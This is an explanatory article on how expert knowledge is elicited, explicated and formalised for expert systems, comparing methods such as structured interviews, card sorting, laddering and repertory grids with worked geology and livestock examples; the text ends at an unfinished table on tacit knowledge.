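# Knowledge elicitation, explication and formalisation: how expert knowledge is prepared for AI systems and where it is lost

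## Knowledge acquisition and its three stages

Knowledge acquisition is the process of getting what people know, or what their documents and data contain, into a form that an AI system can use. The term comes from work on expert systems, programs that researchers began building in the 1960s to match specialists at narrow tasks such as working out the structure of a chemical compound or choosing an antibiotic. Practitioners call this work knowledge engineering.

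### The parts of a knowledge-based system

An expert system is a knowledge-based system, which means that it keeps its knowledge of a subject separate from the procedure that reasons with it. The knowledge is stored in a knowledge base, which *Knowledge level modelling* (Uschold, 1998), a glossary of the field, defines as a set of sentences in a language made for representing knowledge. The reasoner, or inference engine, draws conclusions from those sentences. A domain expert has the knowledge, and a knowledge engineer elicits, models and encodes it.

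Programmers did not always keep the two parts separate. DENDRAL, a chemistry program begun at Stanford in the mid-1960s, at first stored the atomic weight of carbon in a piece of code named WEIGHT. Adding an element or isotope meant rewriting the code, as DENDRAL's builders recall in *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book on MYCIN, a later Stanford program that advised physicians on infections. They moved such facts into simple lists that were trivial to extend.

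A small example shows the parts at work. Purdue University's *Building Expert Systems*, a course module, sketches an adviser for farmers whose animals are doing badly indoors. Two rules for such a program might look like this:

```
Rule 1  IF   the animals are huddling
        AND  the animals are shivering
        AND  all pens are affected
        THEN the animals are too cold

Rule 2  IF   the animals are too cold
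        AND  the insulation is poor
        THEN recommend adding insulation
```

A farmer reports that the animals are huddling and shivering in every pen and that the insulation is thin. The reasoner compares these facts with the rules and finds that all three conditions of Rule 1 hold, so it "fires" the rule and adds a new fact, that the animals are too cold. Both conditions of Rule 2 now hold, so the reasoner fires it and recommends that the farmer insulate. This reasoner works forward from the facts. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* explains that MYCIN mostly worked backward, starting from a conclusion it had to establish and asking the physician for the facts that would support it.

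In either direction, the reasoner can use only what is in the knowledge base. If the farmer reports trouble in a single pen, Rule 1 does not fire and the program recommends nothing, although a human adviser would know what to ask next.

### Why acquisition became the bottleneck

An expert system's reasoning program can be reused for many subjects, but engineers and experts have to build a new knowledge base for each one. Kamen (1987), in *Knowledge Acquisition*, a survey of tools for the US Navy, reports that engineers removed the medical rules from MYCIN and used the remaining shell to build one system that interprets lung tests and another for structural analysis. Collecting the knowledge for each subject took months or years of work, and Kamen called it the largest single problem in developing expert systems.

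The DENDRAL team had noticed the difficulty by 1970. Nwana, Paton and colleagues (1991), in *Facilitating the Development of Knowledge Based Systems*, trace the word "bottleneck" to the principle, put forward in 1977 by DENDRAL co-founder Edward Feigenbaum, that a system's performance depends critically on how much knowledge it contains. If so, the rate at which people can supply knowledge limits what the system can do, however good its reasoner is.

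Knowledge acquisition is difficult partly because the engineer knows far less about the subject than the expert does, and the words an expert uses with a novice are often too loose for solving real problems. Practitioners disagreed about where the main difficulty lay. Kamen thought it was in finding out what knowledge the system needed, not in translating that knowledge for the machine. The MYCIN team thought it was in helping the expert to conceptualise and structure the subject. A 1989 survey by O'Neill and Morris, reported by Nwana and colleagues, found that British developers had trouble making sense of the mass of material they got from experts, but did not regard getting it as a problem in itself.

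These are the judgements of people who built systems, not measurements of how they spent their time, though none of them places the main difficulty in the final coding. Chan and Benbasat (1991), in *Case research on knowledge acquisition*, remark that companies were building expert systems at an increasing rate despite the bottleneck. An editor introducing two papers on the *problem of knowledge elicitation* called the bottleneck an "early slogan" that had led many researchers to work on methods, and wrote that it was very unclear whether industry used the results.

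### One sentence through three stages

Suppose Rule 1 began as a conversation in which a knowledge engineer asked an adviser on livestock housing how to tell that a barn is too cold. The adviser answered, "If they're all huddled up and shivering they're cold, so insulate or put a heater in, but if it's just the one pen I'd go and look for a draught."

**Elicitation** means getting an expert to say or show what they know. The engineer asks questions or sets tasks, and the result is a record such as a transcript, a recording, a set of sorted cards or a filled-in grid. Nwana and colleagues call this record "raw data". The adviser's sentence goes into the transcript as spoken, with its ambiguities unresolved. "They" could mean pigs or calves, and the "or" between insulation and a heater leaves the choice open.

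**Explication** turns that record into defined concepts, relations, conditions and reasoning steps that people can read and check before anyone writes code. From the adviser's sentence the engineer might produce these notes:

- *Too cold* describes the state of the animals, not the temperature of the air. The signs are huddling and shivering.
- If animals in every pen show the signs, conclude that they are too cold.
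- If they are too cold, add insulation or a heater. *Ask: what decides between the two?*
- If only one pen shows the signs, inspect it for a draught.

The question in the third note matters as much as the statements. Purdue University's module illustrates how much knowledge such short advice can depend on. To judge whether animals are cold, an adviser may also consider whether the floor is dry and well bedded, where in the pen the animals stay, and whether their hair stands on end. The choice of heater depends on the animals' age, the climate, the local price of fuel and the building regulations, among other things.

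**Formalisation** writes the explicated statements in a language with fixed syntax and semantics, which means that rules determine which expressions are allowed and each expression has a definite meaning. The second note becomes Rule 1. "Huddled up" is now a condition that either holds or does not, and the farmer at the keyboard has to decide which.

The boundaries between the stages depend on what each product has to do. A transcript can be accurate even when the words it records are vague. An explication has to commit to one reading of those words, in a form that lets the adviser check whether it is what they meant. A formal rule has to run, and the reasoner will apply it exactly as written, whatever the engineer intended.

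Several kinds of system now use the results. Rule interpreters apply if-then statements, as in the barn example, and ontology reasoners derive consequences from formal definitions of the kinds of things in a subject and how they relate. Language models can take the knowledge as ordinary text, so an explicated document may be used without being formalised.

### Other divisions of the same work

No standard prescribes these three stages or their names. Uschold found that usage varied so much that agreement on one set of terms was arguably impossible. Bech, Moens and Navarretta (1993), in *Strategies in NLP knowledge engineering*, complained of an "ever burgeoning terminology" and added their own definitions.

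The best-known scheme has five stages. Chan and Benbasat attribute it to a 1983 chapter by Buchanan and colleagues, while Purdue University credits a 1986 book by Waterman. *Identification* defines the problem, the participants and the resources. *Conceptualisation* finds the key concepts and relations, largely through interviews. *Formalisation* organises them into formal representations, *implementation* codes those representations in a particular tool, and *testing* checks the result.

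Bech and colleagues, who were building knowledge bases for text-processing programs, divide the work differently. The first stage, *definition*, is deciding what knowledge the system needs. The second, *elicitation*, involves extracting the knowledge from its sources, analysing and interpreting it, and "pre-encoding" it in an operational representation. The third, *encoding*, is writing it down in the chosen format.

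*Developing Knowledge-Based Systems with MIKE*, by Angele, Fensel and colleagues, describes a third scheme, which comes closest to the three stages. Each step produces its own document. Elicitation yields "knowledge protocols" in natural language. Interpretation yields a "structure model", which has a fixed framework but building blocks that are still free text. Formalisation replaces that text with expressions in KARL, an executable language.

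| Scheme | Elicitation | Explication | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan and colleagues | conceptualisation (interviews) | conceptualisation, early formalisation | late formalisation, implementation |
| Bech and colleagues | extracting | analysis | pre-encoding, encoding |
| Angele and colleagues | elicitation | interpretation | formalisation |

The fit is loose. Identification, definition and testing are not in the table because they come before or after the knowledge changes form. The same word can also refer to different work. "Elicitation", as Bech and colleagues use the term, continues almost until coding, so a claim that "elicitation is the hard part" means something different under their scheme than under MIKE. The middle stage has the least settled name. Paton, Nwana and colleagues call it "knowledge analysis" in *Foundations of a Structured Approach to Characterising Domain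 Knowledge* and argue that builders skip it too often.

Their complaint goes against the advice of Buchanan and colleagues, who told engineers to formalise and implement as soon as they had written down the key concepts. Buchanan and colleagues warned against the temptation to analyse a problem completely before building a trial system, writing that "experience has shown that to be a mistake". A prototype gives the expert something to react to and exposes errors that nobody would have found on paper. Nwana and colleagues reply that this advice assumes an engineer can find the structure of a subject very early, with little or no analysis, and that going straight from talk to rules invites "misinterpretation and underinterpretation". A prototype is good at revealing errors that affect the cases somebody tries, but much worse at revealing a condition that no test case touches, which an expert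 reading a page of plain statements might catch.

In practice the stages overlap and repeat. Bech and colleagues would confine the repetition to their elicitation phase, while Angele and colleagues run the whole process as a spiral, with a testable prototype at the end of each turn. Chan and Benbasat observed one real project, the Remoteness Advisor, a system on the law of negligence. Its expert, a law professor, met its engineer, a lawyer turned doctoral student, for six sessions of about an hour and a half between October 1987 and February 1988. In the first session the two were already discussing the structure of the finished system and how it should appear to users, and they had arrived with different structures in mind. Neither could fully describe afterwards how their ideas had developed. The sessions did not divide cleanly into three stages, because the stages distinguish kinds of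 work and a single conversation can include all of them.

### Four kinds of loss

Knowledge can go wrong in each kind of work, and the barn example is enough to show how.

*Omission* is the simplest case. The adviser's remark about the draught is missing from the knowledge base, as it is from the two rules above, so the farmer with one bad pen gets no advice.

In *distortion*, knowledge is passed on but its meaning changes. An engineer who takes "cold" to mean a low thermometer reading has written a usable rule about the wrong thing. Purdue University's module warns against this interpretation because a building's temperature does not accurately indicate the animals' comfort.

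*Unwarranted addition* means adding something that no source supports. The adviser left the choice between insulation and a heater open, but the engineer has to give the program an answer and writes "heater first" because it sounds sensible. Adding material is not a fault in itself. In the negligence project, the engineer proposed new categories for the expert's scheme, and radioactivity was added to a list of causes of damage that had mentioned only inflammable substances. However, that engineer was a lawyer working face to face with the expert, who could have objected.

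The fourth kind is *loss of the conditions* under which something holds. If Rule 1 loses its third line, "all pens are affected", what remains is often true and will pass most tests, but a farmer with one draughty pen now gets advice to insulate the barn. Strictly, this is a kind of omission, but it needs its own name because its effect is so different. The system confidently answers a case the expert would have treated differently, whereas it would give no answer if the whole piece of advice were missing.

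All four require something to compare the result with. Researchers dispute whether acquisition transfers knowledge the expert already holds or builds a new model, so the safest comparison is with what the expert said, did or would accept on reading it.

An engineer cannot repair such losses at a later stage using only that stage's materials. If one adviser said "all" and another did not, but the engineer's notes leave the word out, both interviews lead to identical notes, and nobody coding from them can tell which adviser they came from. An engineer who knows about pigs might guess the missing condition, but the guess is an addition until somebody checks it, even if it is right. The engineer has to go back to a source, which MIKE makes easier by linking each concept and inference in the structure model to the passage of the protocol that describes it. The links help only if the adviser's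 words are in the protocol; otherwise the engineer has to find the adviser again.

Knowing when to return to an earlier stage is harder. Shaw and Gaines (1996), in *Requirements Acquisition*, point out that experts can check a version written for people, and engineers can check a program against its formal specification, but the step from the readable version to the formal one is "extremely difficult to check". The expert can no longer follow the notation, and a formal check establishes only that the program matches the specification. Running the system on cases helps because a wrong answer reveals an error, though not which stage caused it. In MYCIN's routine, the engineer reran old cases after every change to the rules and took any problems back to the expert.

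## Elicitation: methods for getting knowledge from an expert

Shadbolt writes in *Eliciting Expertise*, a practical guide to the methods, that almost every knowledge engineer starts by planning an interview. Shadbolt calls interviewing and watching experts at work "natural" methods, because experts already explain and display what they know in these ways. "Contrived" methods set the expert an unfamiliar task, such as sorting cards or comparing things in threes. *Eliciting knowledge from experts* (Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1995) instead uses three categories: analysis of the tasks experts usually perform, interviews, and contrived tasks that reveal reasoning without necessarily asking about it.

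Shadbolt's examples mostly come from geologists identifying igneous rocks, which form when molten rock cools. Rock that cools slowly, deep underground, grows coarse crystals and is called intrusive or plutonic. Rock that cools quickly near the surface has fine crystals and is called extrusive or volcanic. Geologists also distinguish the rocks by colour and by minerals such as quartz and olivine. Because several methods are used on the same rocks, their results can be compared.

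### The structured interview

The engineer first asks the expert for a ten-minute outline of the task, covering the possible outcomes, the variables that affect the choice among them, and the main rules that connect variables to outcomes. The engineer then goes through the rules one by one, asking when each applies and when it does not, until the expert has nothing to add. Shadbolt advises keeping to a fixed set of questions, or probes, as far as possible.

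| Probe | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Could you tell me about a typical case? | an overview of tasks and concepts |
| Can you tell me about the last case you encountered? | an overview through one instance |
| Why would you do that? | turning an assertion into a rule |
| How would you do that? | more detailed rules |
| When would you do that? Is that always the case? | how general the rule is |
| What alternatives are there? | further rules |
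| What if it were not the case that...? | rules for when a condition fails |
| Can you tell me more about...? | restarting an expert who has dried up |
| Can you tell me about an unusual case? | rare cases and special procedures |

The questions about generality and failed conditions help the engineer avoid losing the conditions on a rule. If the livestock adviser had said only that huddled, shivering animals are cold, the engineer's best chance of hearing about the single draughty pen would have been to ask, "Is that always the case?"

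In Shadbolt's sample interview, a geologist says that the next step is to look at the grain size. Asked why, the geologist explains how crystals grow and what their size indicates about where the rock formed. Asked for alternatives to coarse and fine grain, the geologist mentions glasses, which cooled so fast that they have no visible structure. The next thing to look at is colour, because lighter rocks have more quartz. Shadbolt draws two rules from this exchange, which in plain words are:

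```
IF   the crystals are coarse
THEN the rock is plutonic

IF   the rock is light-coloured
THEN it contains a lot of quartz
```

The geologist had called colour "a good indicator" of quartz, which is a weaker claim than the second rule. Shadbolt says that such rules may need refining later and suggests asking the expert whether they are true and how far they apply.

An unstructured interview builds rapport and gives the engineer a broad view of the subject, although coverage may be patchy and the transcript hard to analyse. In "teachback", the engineer explains the subject back to the expert, who corrects the account. Interviews of any kind can recover only what the expert can put into words.

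### Thinking aloud

Protocol analysis starts with a record of an expert solving problems. The expert usually thinks aloud while working, but a second expert may give a running commentary instead, or the expert may watch a recording afterwards and explain it. The engineer picks a few representative problems, lets the expert practise on a simple task, records the session and transcribes it promptly, before people forget what half-finished remarks meant. The engineer then breaks the transcript into small units, such as actions and assertions, and looks for rules and procedures among them.

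Even a short transcript takes a lot of work to analyse. In Shadbolt's example, a geologist picks up a specimen, remarks that it is fairly coarse-grained with big orthoclase crystals, and almost at once identifies it as Shap granite, a common teaching specimen that "everybody's seen". The geologist then mentions the pink colour, the cleavage of the feldspars, the clear quartz and the small black flakes of biotite. An engineer could turn these remarks into a rule for recognising Shap granite. The rule would describe the rock fairly well, but it may not reflect how the geologist recognised it, because most of those features were mentioned only after the specimen had been named.

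The same transcript also records the geologist holding the specimen up to the window to see the quartz, which an interview could easily have missed. Protocol analysis is good at catching such actions and their order, and it lets the engineer check whether experts do what they say they do.

Its main weakness is that it covers only a few problems, because sessions are long and tire the expert. It is difficult to derive general principles from so few cases. Talking can also disturb a practised skill, just as consciously attending to every gear change disturbs driving. And an engineer who knows little geology may not realise that the expert applied the same test to two specimens for different purposes.

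### The critical decision method

Firefighters and emergency doctors have to assess changing situations and act quickly, so they can hardly stop to think aloud. Gary Klein and colleagues developed the critical decision method for this kind of work in the 1980s. It combines an interview with the study of a real problem, and a session typically lasts about two hours.

The expert begins by recounting one incident from their own experience that involved a critical decision. The engineer then takes the expert back through it three times:

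1. *Timeline.* They put the events in order and establish the points at which the expert made a decision.
2. *Deepening.* At each point the engineer asks for the cues ("What were you seeing, hearing, smelling?"), the information used, the goals, and any earlier incident that came to mind.
3. *What if.* The engineer asks which other courses of action were available, what mistakes are likely at that point, what a novice might have done, and what would have changed if a key feature had been different.

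The result is a record of the expert's decisions and their circumstances, including options the expert rejected and would probably not have mentioned in a general interview. The method depends on memory, though. Shadbolt has seen experts in high-workload jobs merge several incidents into one fluent story and then become confused when asked for the timeline, so the first pass also serves to check whether the incident happened as told. The method works less well where a team shares the task, because each member may handle only one part and never learn whether their judgement was right.

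### Card sorting and the andesite rule

In a card sort, the engineer writes the names of things on cards, and needs to know only enough about the subject to do this. The expert sorts the cards into piles according to some distinction, and names the distinction and each pile. The expert then sorts the same cards again by a different distinction, and continues until no new distinctions come to mind.

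In Shadbolt's example, the cards named 18 igneous rocks that the expert had described in a structured interview. The expert sorted the cards in seven ways.

| Rock | Grain | Colour | Emplacement | Olivine | Quartz | Silica | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adamellite | coarse | light | intrusive | always | always | under 68% | very light |
| Andesite | fine | medium | extrusive | never | possibly | under 68% | medium |
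| Basalt | fine | medium | extrusive | possibly | possibly | under 68% | dense |
| Dacite | fine | medium | extrusive | never | possibly | about 68% | light |
| Diorite | coarse | medium | intrusive | never | possibly | under 68% | medium |
| Dolerite | medium | dark | intrusive | possibly | possibly | under 68% | dense |
| Dunite | coarse | dark | intrusive | always | never | under 68% | very dense |
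| Gabbro | coarse | medium | intrusive | possibly | possibly | under 68% | dense |
| Granodiorite | coarse | light | intrusive | never | always | about 68% | very light |
| Granite | coarse | light | intrusive | never | always | over 68% | very light |
| Lherzolite | coarse | dark | intrusive | always | never | under 68% | very dense |
| Microgranite | medium | light | intrusive | never | always | over 68% | very light |
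| Peridotite | coarse | dark | intrusive | always | never | under 68% | very dense |
| Picrite basalt | fine | dark | extrusive | always | never | under 68% | dense |
| Rhyodacite | fine | light | extrusive | never | always | over 68% | light |
| Rhyolite | coarse | light | extrusive | never | always | over 68% | very light |
| Syenite | coarse | light | intrusive | never | always | under 68% | medium |
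| Trachyte | fine | light | extrusive | never | possibly | under 68% | light |

Reading across the row for andesite gives a rule:

```
IF   the grain size is fine
AND  the colour is medium (mesocratic)
AND  the emplacement is extrusive
AND  it does not contain olivine
AND  it may possibly contain quartz
AND  it contains less than 68% silica
AND  its density is medium
THEN the rock is andesite
```

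Shadbolt finds such rules cumbersome and notes that some conditions may be redundant, since a fine-grained rock is bound to be extrusive. Only two of the seven conditions are needed here, because andesite is the only one of the 18 rocks with fine grain and medium density. But a rule with just those two conditions is safe only for the rocks on the cards. A nineteenth rock with fine grain, medium density and plenty of olivine would satisfy the short rule but not the long one.

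The table's rows for dunite, lherzolite and peridotite are identical, so no rule based on these seven sorts can distinguish them. Each of the two interview rules also has one exception. The table lists rhyolite as coarse but extrusive, which conflicts with the rule that coarse rocks are plutonic, and trachyte as light-coloured but only "possibly" containing quartz. The rhyolite entry is probably a slip, because geologists normally describe rhyolite as fine-grained. Trachyte looks like a real exception, which the phrase "a good indicator" allows for but the rule does not.

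Card sorting is quick and the results are easy to analyse. It works with pictures such as X-rays as well as words, and it can show experts structure in their knowledge that they had never articulated. But experts may switch from one distinction to another partway through a sort, or simplify and leave out important caveats. Shadbolt therefore recommends recording the session, since experts often mention these caveats in passing while moving the cards. The finished table also doesn't show which property a geologist would check first.

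### Laddering, and the same rocks again

In laddering, the expert and the engineer build a diagram of the subject together, starting from a single item. The engineer moves down the diagram by asking for examples of the item, across by asking for alternatives, and up by asking what several items have in common. To learn the items' properties, the engineer asks "How can you tell it is...?" and "What is the key difference between...?"

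In Shadbolt's sample laddering session, the engineer first asks a geologist how to recognise dacite. The geologist begins to describe examining the fresh and weathered surfaces, the grain size and the relationship between the grains, but the engineer interrupts to ask what the grain size is. Briefly confused, the geologist answers "medium grained" and never returns to the examination. An interviewer using protocol analysis would have wanted to hear the rest of the description, but the engineer needs a value for the laddering diagram.

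From there the engineer collects other medium-grained rocks, then coarse and fine ones. "What about others" produces a texture that the three sizes do not cover, in which large grains sit in a fine-grained mass. The geologist also divides the rocks by quartz content into acidic (high), intermediate (low) and basic (none). Shadbolt reads rules off the resulting hierarchy, including one for dacite, which in plain words is:

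```
IF   the grain is medium
AND  the quartz content is low (intermediate)
THEN dacite is a possibility
```

In the card sort, however, dacite is fine-grained. Nine rocks have a simple grain size in both sessions, and the answers differ for three of them.

| Rock | Card sort | Laddering |
|---|---|---|
| Dacite | fine | medium |
| Granodiorite | coarse | medium |
| Microgranite | medium | fine |

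The quartz answers conflict as well. Gabbro, basalt, dolerite and trachyte have no quartz in the laddering session but possibly have some in the card sort. The conflict is more serious for andesite, which possibly contains quartz in the card sort, but which the geologist groups with granite as a high-quartz rock in the laddering session. Shadbolt later gives "Andesite has a high quartz content" as an example of domain knowledge obtained by laddering.

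Shadbolt does not say whether the same expert gave both sets of answers. Two geologists might draw the line between fine and medium grain in different places, or one geologist might have been careless while listing rocks quickly. The engineer would need to know which, because a difference in definition requires a decision about terms, while a slip only needs correcting. Geologists ordinarily class dacite as fine-grained, microgranite as medium and granodiorite as coarse, which favours the card sort on all three. But rhyolite ended up in the coarse pile in the card sort, so trusting one method throughout would not solve the problem.

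If the finished program had only the laddering rule for dacite, a user's fine-grained specimen would not match. If it had the rules from both sessions, it would recognise dacite at two grain sizes, although neither session supports both.

### Repertory grids

The repertory grid comes from the work of George Kelly, a psychologist who studied how people interpret the world. Kelly defined a construct as a way in which at least two things are alike and contrast with a third. The engineer presents three items and asks the expert which two are alike and how they differ from the third. The answer gives a construct with two poles, such as small and large. The expert then rates every item on that construct, and the engineer repeats the process with other sets of three until no new constructs emerge.

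*Beyond the Repertory Grid* (Bradshaw, Ford and colleagues, 1993) gives an example from the diagnosis of abnormal movement in the heart wall. A physician compares a normal heart with two kinds of abnormality and says that one abnormality shows a "blue finger", while the other and the normal heart do not. The presence or absence of the blue finger becomes a construct, and the physician rates eight conditions on it from 1 to 3. In the project behind this example, the expert mentioned the blue finger, the key diagnostic sign, only after he had completed a grid.

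Bradshaw and colleagues argue that comparing items in threes matters. Experts can easily list terms that describe their subject, but many of those terms don't help distinguish one case from another. Comparing three items makes the expert look for a difference that separates them. Constructs that come from comparing only two items tend not to apply much beyond those two.

Once the grid is full, a program looks for items with similar ratings. In Shadbolt's example, an expert has rated the planets from 1 to 7 on seven constructs. On size, for instance, Mercury is rated 1 and Jupiter 7. A simple way to compare two planets is to add up the differences between their ratings. The greatest possible total is 42 (six on each of seven constructs), so two planets whose ratings differ by a total of five are 1 − 5/42, or about 88 per cent, alike. In Shadbolt's grid, Neptune and Uranus are about 88 per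 cent similar, Jupiter and Saturn about 82 per cent, and the two pairs join into one group at about 80 per cent. An astronomer would recognise this group as the gas giants, a concept that was not in the grid.

The program also clusters constructs. It groups temperature with distance from the sun, which may point to a causal connection. It also generates implications such as "high density → hot", which is correct in all eight cases it covers, and "big → ringed", which is correct in seven out of eight. With so few planets, such patterns can arise by coincidence, so the expert has to decide which ones are meaningful. A grid can only include distinctions that apply to all its items, and it does not record how an expert works through a problem.

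### The limited-information task

In the "twenty questions" task, the engineer has a problem in mind and tells the expert almost nothing about it. The expert has to ask for each fact, and the engineer gives short answers from a prepared sheet. The questions show which facts the expert considers relevant, and their order shows how the expert approaches a problem.

Shadbolt's example is the choice of lighting for factory inspection. The expert first asks about the industry, the material, the size of the object and how many of its surfaces need inspecting, and then about the fault, which is pencil marks half an inch long on dark, unfinished wood. Shadbolt derives the rule that a black fault on a dark object makes contrast a problem. But the expert also said they would look at the job at this point, because graphite sometimes reflects light and "it depends on the wood". The rule leaves out this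 step, which determines how to handle the contrast.

It is useful to know the order in which an expert asks questions, because a program that asks for the right facts in an order no expert would follow can put other experts off. The method needs an engineer who knows enough to invent a plausible problem and answer questions about it. It also covers only one case at a time, and some experts are uncomfortable with it. Instead of inventing problems themselves, some engineers have one expert play a client who telephones another for advice, though experts sometimes set each other extremely hard cases.

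### What the comparisons measured

One of the earliest comparisons of elicitation methods involved aerial photo interpreters, who work out the rocks, soils and land use of an area from photographs. Hoffman (1984), in *Methodological preliminaries to the development of an expert system for aerial photo interpretation*, tried three ways of drawing out their reasoning and counted how many statements of inference each produced per minute.

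| Method | People | Time | Inferences per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview about a list of published rules | 1 | 10 hours | 1.2 |
| Limited-information task | 2 | 15 minutes per pair of photographs | 1.9 and 2.9 |
| "Tough cases" discussed by two interpreters | 2 | 60 minutes | 1.8 |

For the interview, Hoffman compiled 1,427 categories, features and implications from textbooks and asked an expert to correct them. The expert changed or deleted 431 and added 209. Many of the changes concerned how often something holds. For example, the expert changed "can" to "usually" in an entry about long dunes occurring in clusters. In the limited-information task, the interpreters looked at a pair of photographs for one minute, without maps or other background information. They then described the area from memory and discussed the photographs with Hoffman. The tough cases included a wartime naval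 airfield that a weather-balloon company had since taken over.

The limited-information task looks the most productive, but the rates cover only the time spent with the experts. Hoffman reports that transcribing the recordings took about two minutes for every minute of tape. Adding that time cuts the rates for the two recorded methods to about a third, between 0.6 and 1.0 a minute. This puts the interview ahead, because the expert's corrections needed no transcription. But Hoffman had spent about 60 hours compiling the list, and if those hours count, the interview yielded only about 0.15 changes or additions a minute. The study used one or two people per method and different material for each, so it cannot settle which method is best, but it shows that the ranking depends on whether preparation and transcription are counted as well as the experts' time.

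Schweickert, Burton and colleagues (1987), in *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques*, used a structured interview, twenty questions and a card sort to elicit an expert's knowledge of lighting for factory inspection. Two knowledge engineers independently extracted rules from the interview and twenty-questions transcripts. The interview and twenty questions produced about the same number of rules, and the card sort produced fewer. The engineers did not always find the same rules in a transcript, and they agreed slightly less often on twenty questions than on the interview. After they had settled their differences, a smaller share of the twenty-questions rules could go into the working program. When the engineers posted the agreed rules to the expert, she accepted a similar proportion from each method.

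That study relied on a single expert. *The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods* (Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow, 1999) reviews the larger studies that followed. *A formal evaluation of knowledge elicitation techniques for expert systems* (Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1988) reports the first of these, which tested 32 geology students on igneous rocks. Each student did either a structured interview or protocol analysis, followed by either laddering or a card sort. The researchers repeated the design with 32 geography students on glacial features, and then with professional archaeologists, eight on flints and eight on pottery.

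To compare the methods, the researchers rewrote everything as simple if-then rules in English, counted the clauses and divided by the time taken:

```
gain per minute =  number of clauses
                   ---------------------------------------
                   minutes of elicitation
                   + minutes of transcription and encoding
```

Suppose two half-hour sessions each produce 60 clauses, but one transcript takes 90 minutes to encode and the other takes 30. Counting both session and encoding time, the first method produces 0.5 clauses per minute and the second produces 1.0. Laddering and sorting benefit from the inclusion of encoding time because their results are already close to the form of a rule.

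Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues (1990), in *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques*, report that protocol analysis was the least efficient of the four methods used with the archaeologists, despite its popularity. It captured a large amount of knowledge but took a lot of time. The contrived methods did well throughout the series, although experts often felt that they were performing badly at them, so an expert's opinion of a method did not indicate its value.

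The students' results could also be used to estimate coverage, because their teachers could supply a full account of the subject for comparison. Together, the 32 geology students covered the subject well, but each alone covered only about 30 per cent of it. They seem to have known more than this, since they made very few wrong identifications during protocol analysis. Shadbolt and colleagues quote an earlier review's conclusion that individual sessions leave much of the decision-making behind an identification unstated. The geography students' results were broadly similar. The experiments gave no comparable figure for leading experts, because there was no higher authority to supply the full account. Still, a knowledge engineer who relies on one or two sessions with one person should expect large omissions, even if that person makes no mistakes.

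Individual differences affect the yield too. In an experiment by Corbridge and colleagues, introverts took longer to interview than extroverts but produced more rules.

In the final test of the 1990 study, the researchers ran elicitation sessions with people who knew nothing about the subject, and these people built plausible knowledge bases from common sense alone. Counting clauses therefore cannot distinguish expertise from sensible guesswork, and an expert who strays outside their field may add such guesses without anyone noticing.

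### Do different methods reach different knowledge?

Different types of knowledge, such as concepts, procedures and rules of thumb, may require different methods of elicitation. *Development of a Structured Method for Knowledge Elicitation* (Swaffield, 1990) traces this idea to a 1984 paper by Gammack and Young, and Shadbolt calls a version of it the differential access hypothesis. If this idea is right, an engineer who only conducts interviews will miss some kinds of knowledge, however long the interviews last.

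Experiments offer some support for this. Shadbolt and colleagues report that knowledge from the contrived methods tended to complement knowledge from the natural ones, and that protocol analysis reached some knowledge that was difficult to get in other ways. The physician's blue finger fits this pattern.

But in the design they describe, the natural method always came first, so some of the new material in the second session may have appeared only because the person had spent longer thinking about the subject. The physician, too, may have needed more time rather than a grid. A better test would use the same method twice with some people and switch methods with others, then compare what each group adds in the second session.

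The scoring creates a different problem, because if-then clauses are well suited to recording that andesite is fine-grained, but much less suited to recording that a geologist looks at the weathered surface first. Protocol analysis ought to be best at capturing this knowledge of procedure, so counting clauses probably underrates that method. Shadbolt and colleagues acknowledge that another notation might have given very different results from the same sessions. Nearly all the tasks also involved identifying, classifying or diagnosing something, which suits card sorts and ladders. It is much less clear how the methods would compare on design or planning.

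The evidence justifies using more than one method, as Shadbolt recommends, but does not show that any kind of knowledge is out of reach of a patient interviewer. Different results from two methods may also conflict rather than complement each other. In a count of clauses, the medium-grained dacite from the laddering session would be counted as an addition to the card sort's results, although the two statements conflict and a geologist would have to decide between them.

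## What experts cannot or do not say

The people in the elicitation experiments said less than they knew. One common explanation is that skill itself makes some omissions unavoidable. The argument runs as follows:

1. With practice, parts of a skill become automatic.
2. People cannot report the steps they carry out automatically.
3. Interviews capture only what people report.
4. Interviews therefore miss part of any practised skill.

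If this is right, more interviews and better questions will not recover the missing part. But this limit applies only to interviews. An engineer who films a geologist holding a specimen up to the window records that step even if the geologist never mentions it.

### Polanyi and the Dreyfus brothers

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". In his best-known example, we can recognise a face among a thousand others without being able to say how. In his view, all knowing, not only practised skill, involves relying on some things in order to attend to another. We rely on the features to see the face, and a pianist relies on finger movements to play the piece. A pianist who starts attending to the fingers may have to stop playing.

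In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi explained the physics of staying upright on a bicycle. At a given angle of lean, the rider must steer a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride. A rule can therefore describe a skill correctly without being what the skilled person knows.

Polanyi also mentioned a police technique in which witnesses build up a face by choosing from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. Witnesses can communicate much that they could not have described, but Polanyi argued that they still cannot say how they match the pictures to their memory. The technique is more encouraging for knowledge engineers, because it recovers the face without that explanation. Card sorts with X-rays work similarly.

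Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an engineer, attacked expert systems more directly in *Mind over Machine* (1986). They described five stages of skill: novice, advanced beginner, competence, proficiency and expertise. A novice driver changes gear at a speed the instructor has specified, while an expert responds to the whole situation, including the hill and the sound of the engine. According to the Dreyfus brothers, the expert recognises the situation as similar to earlier ones and does what worked then, rather than applying the novice's rules faster or unconsciously. They argued that when a knowledge engineer insists on rules, the expert falls back on those that beginners learn, and a program that follows them will be competent at best.

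The Dreyfus brothers' claim goes further than the argument from automatic steps, because if they are right, there are no rules to recover. If experts still follow rules but no longer notice them, an engineer might recover the rules from a textbook or a trainee. In one of the brothers' demonstrations, the chess master Julio Kaplan added numbers he heard at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move, and he more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that Kaplan was not deliberating about his moves, but it doesn't show whether he was matching remembered positions or following rules that had become automatic.

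### Three cases that "tacit" covers

People use "tacit" for at least three kinds of knowledge. Shadbolt distinguishes knowledge that the expert never put into words, such as skill at recognising patterns, from knowledge that the expert learned in words and then practised until it became routine. The third, much more ordinary kind is knowledge that the expert could easily have stated but nobody asked about. The adviser on livestock housing might have all three kinds.

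| Situation | Example | What might recover it |
|---|---|---|
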